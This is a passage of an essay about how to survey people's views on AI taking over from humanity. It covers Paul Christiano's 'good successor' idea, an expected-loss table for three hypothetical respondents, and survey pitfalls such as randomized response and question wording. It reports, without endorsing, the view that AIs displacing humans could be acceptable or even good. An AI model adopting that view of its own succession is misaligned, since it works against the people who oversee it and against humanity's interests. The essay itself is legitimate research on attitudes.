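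These answers predict which evidence would matter to each reader. Learning that AIs will never make art should not bother the first reader, but it should trouble the last one a good deal. If AIs turned out to feel nothing, both readers would lose their reason to welcome them.

In his 2018 essay "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?", AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described two ways in which a universe run by AIs could be good. The AIs might want what we want, or they might want something else but flourish, and we could be happy for them. He called an AI a good successor if it would be reasonable to hand the universe over to it.

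Christiano thought that people who expect to be happy for any AI descendant are picturing it as a child. He wrote that one could just as fairly picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of some strange equivalent of profit. But he also thought that we could be happy for some AIs with goals unlike ours. He argued that if we ran a simulation in which a civilization evolved much as ours did, it would be hard to explain why we deserved the universe and they didn't.

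The interviewer should also ask how the AIs got their goals, because a list of traits doesn't cover this. Someone might accept machines that developed through a long history of their own, but reject machines that had the same art and feelings but were designed by a marketing department to be likeable.

Christiano guessed that AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover about a quarter of the value we lose by failing to align them, but he was very unsure and thought further reflection could move his estimate to zero or above 90%. The third question should therefore accept a range as an answer. Someone who answers "somewhere between 0 and 90" has a strong reason to want more time before anyone makes an irreversible choice.

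### Three people who are not worried

Anna, Ben and Carla all say they aren't worried about AI taking over. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a takeover would end in human extinction. Anna gives a takeover a 2% chance and rates the result at 0, no better than an empty universe. Ben gives it a 70% chance and rates the result at 120. Carla also gives it a 70% chance, but she rates the result at 10 and thinks nobody can prevent a takeover.

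The expected loss from displacement is

L = P × (100 − V)

where P is the chance of displacement and V is the value of the future that follows, on the scale where the human-led future is 100.

| | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of displacement | 2% | 70% | 70% |
| Value of the result | 0 | 120 | 10 |
| Expected loss | 2 | −14 (a gain) | 63 |
| Answer to AI Impacts' main question | 2% | 70% | 70% |
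| Would campaign for a pause | No, there's no need | No, it would do harm | No, it wouldn't work |
| Would prevent displacement if it were certain to work and free | Yes | No | Yes |

If a pollster asks whether they are worried or would campaign for a pause, all three give the same answer. On AI Impacts' main question, Ben looks as alarmed as Carla. Only Ben's answer differs on the last question.

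Evidence about capabilities could change Anna's mind. Kestin and Soares note that AI systems reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted. Enough surprises like that, together with evidence that companies were losing control of their systems, might raise her estimate from 2% to 70%. Her expected loss would then be 70, and she would be more alarmed than Carla. A moral argument would have almost no effect on what she does now, because even if it convinced her that the machines' future would be just as good as ours, her expected loss would only fall from 2 to 0.

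The same evidence about capabilities would please Ben. If it raised his probability of displacement from 70% to 95%, his expected gain would rise from 14 to 19. But his rating of 120 for displacement may depend on a second forecast. Suppose he rates a future of conscious machines at 150 and one of unconscious machines at 0, and thinks there is an 80% chance that they will be conscious, which gives 0.8 × 150 = 120. If research on consciousness lowered that 80% to 40%, his rating would fall to 60. Displacement would then have an expected loss of 0.7 × 40 = 28, so he would oppose it even though his values had not changed.

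If he also valued unconscious machines at 120, this research wouldn't change his position. Only an argument about what is worth having, or about what people may do to each other to get it, could change it. He might, for example, come to think that a company isn't entitled to impose an outcome on everyone just because the outcome is good.

Carla already believes that displacement is likely and bad. She does nothing because she thinks a treaty would lower the chance of displacement from 70% to 69% at most, which would be worth 0.01 × 90, or less than one point. A treaty that governments could verify would be worth 27 points if it lowered the chance to 40%. A working inspection scheme, or a case in which rival companies did stop, would persuade her to act. More frightening stories about AI would probably make her feel worse without getting her to act.

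### Where the questions break down

**Some people won't answer hypotheticals.** Another Astral Codex Ten commenter asked parents whether they would care about the future of an adopted child, a child they had built from electronic components, or a robot carrying their own uploaded mind. He also asked authors whether they would feel closer to a hostile genetic child or to readers whose lives their books had changed. These cases are well chosen because they separate genes, manufacture, personal continuity and shared ideas. But the person he was arguing with had replied that a robot isn't a child, and that uploading yourself is "being a lich", an undead wizard from fantasy fiction.

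The commenter was right to complain that a definition of "child" can't settle whom people care about, but the reply may have been a clumsy way of saying that the speaker cares about children because they are human, and it would have been worth asking. People sometimes have a good reason to hold back, as Peter Thiel may have had when he complained that Douthat's question had many others implicit in it. An interviewer should record a refusal as a refusal rather than as partial agreement.

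**People give answers that sound acceptable.** Kestin and Soares concede that their audience may have felt social pressure to report higher risks after hearing a talk about them, even in an anonymous poll. Social pressure must be much stronger when the question is whether it would be fine if everybody died. It may not always favor the same answer, since Jaron Lanier describes dinners of AI researchers at which it is embarrassing to prefer people.

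Statisticians have a partial remedy called randomized response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965. In one version, each person secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what any particular "yes" means. If a share s of the group would truthfully say yes, the share who do say it is

y = 0.5 + 0.5s, so s = 2y − 1

If 5% of researchers would accept replacement, about 52.5% would say yes. Estimating the true figure involves doubling the share of yes answers, which also doubles the sampling error. With 1,489 people, the number who answered AI Impacts' extinction questions in 2024, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, compared with about 1 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly. An estimate of 5% would therefore be consistent with anything from no successionists to one researcher in ten.

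**"Human" is unclear.** If everybody uploaded their minds and abandoned their bodies, the answer to the second question would be that no biological humans survived, though many of the people who had uploaded would say they were still here. Wording can greatly affect answers even to questions that sound more technical. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers' median date for human-level AI moved by more than 69 years depending on how a survey described it. It would be better to ask separately about uploads, people with edited genes, and machines that were never human.

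The order of questions may matter too. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections to the way AI Impacts frames its question about extinction. If asking about extinction puts frightening ideas into people's heads, asking how good or bad it would be could affect their answers in less predictable ways. AI Impacts already randomly assigns different versions of some questions to check for such effects. A survey that asked for both forecasts and valuations could also randomize their order.

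**A conditional question can be a trap.** Suppose a researcher says he would accept replacement by AIs that were conscious, kind and wiser than us, if every living person had freely agreed. A journalist then reports that he would accept the end of the human race, leaving out the conditions that made up most of his answer. A humanist can be trapped in the opposite direction if someone asks whether she would delete a billion happy machines to save one person, then calls her a bigot for hesitating, whichever answer she leans towards.

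Anyone who asks these questions should put them to both sides, print each question next to its answer, and be ready to answer first. It also helps to ask for the forecast in the same conversation, because the researcher in the headline might think there is only a one in a thousand chance that AIs will meet his conditions, and want the companies to stop tomorrow.
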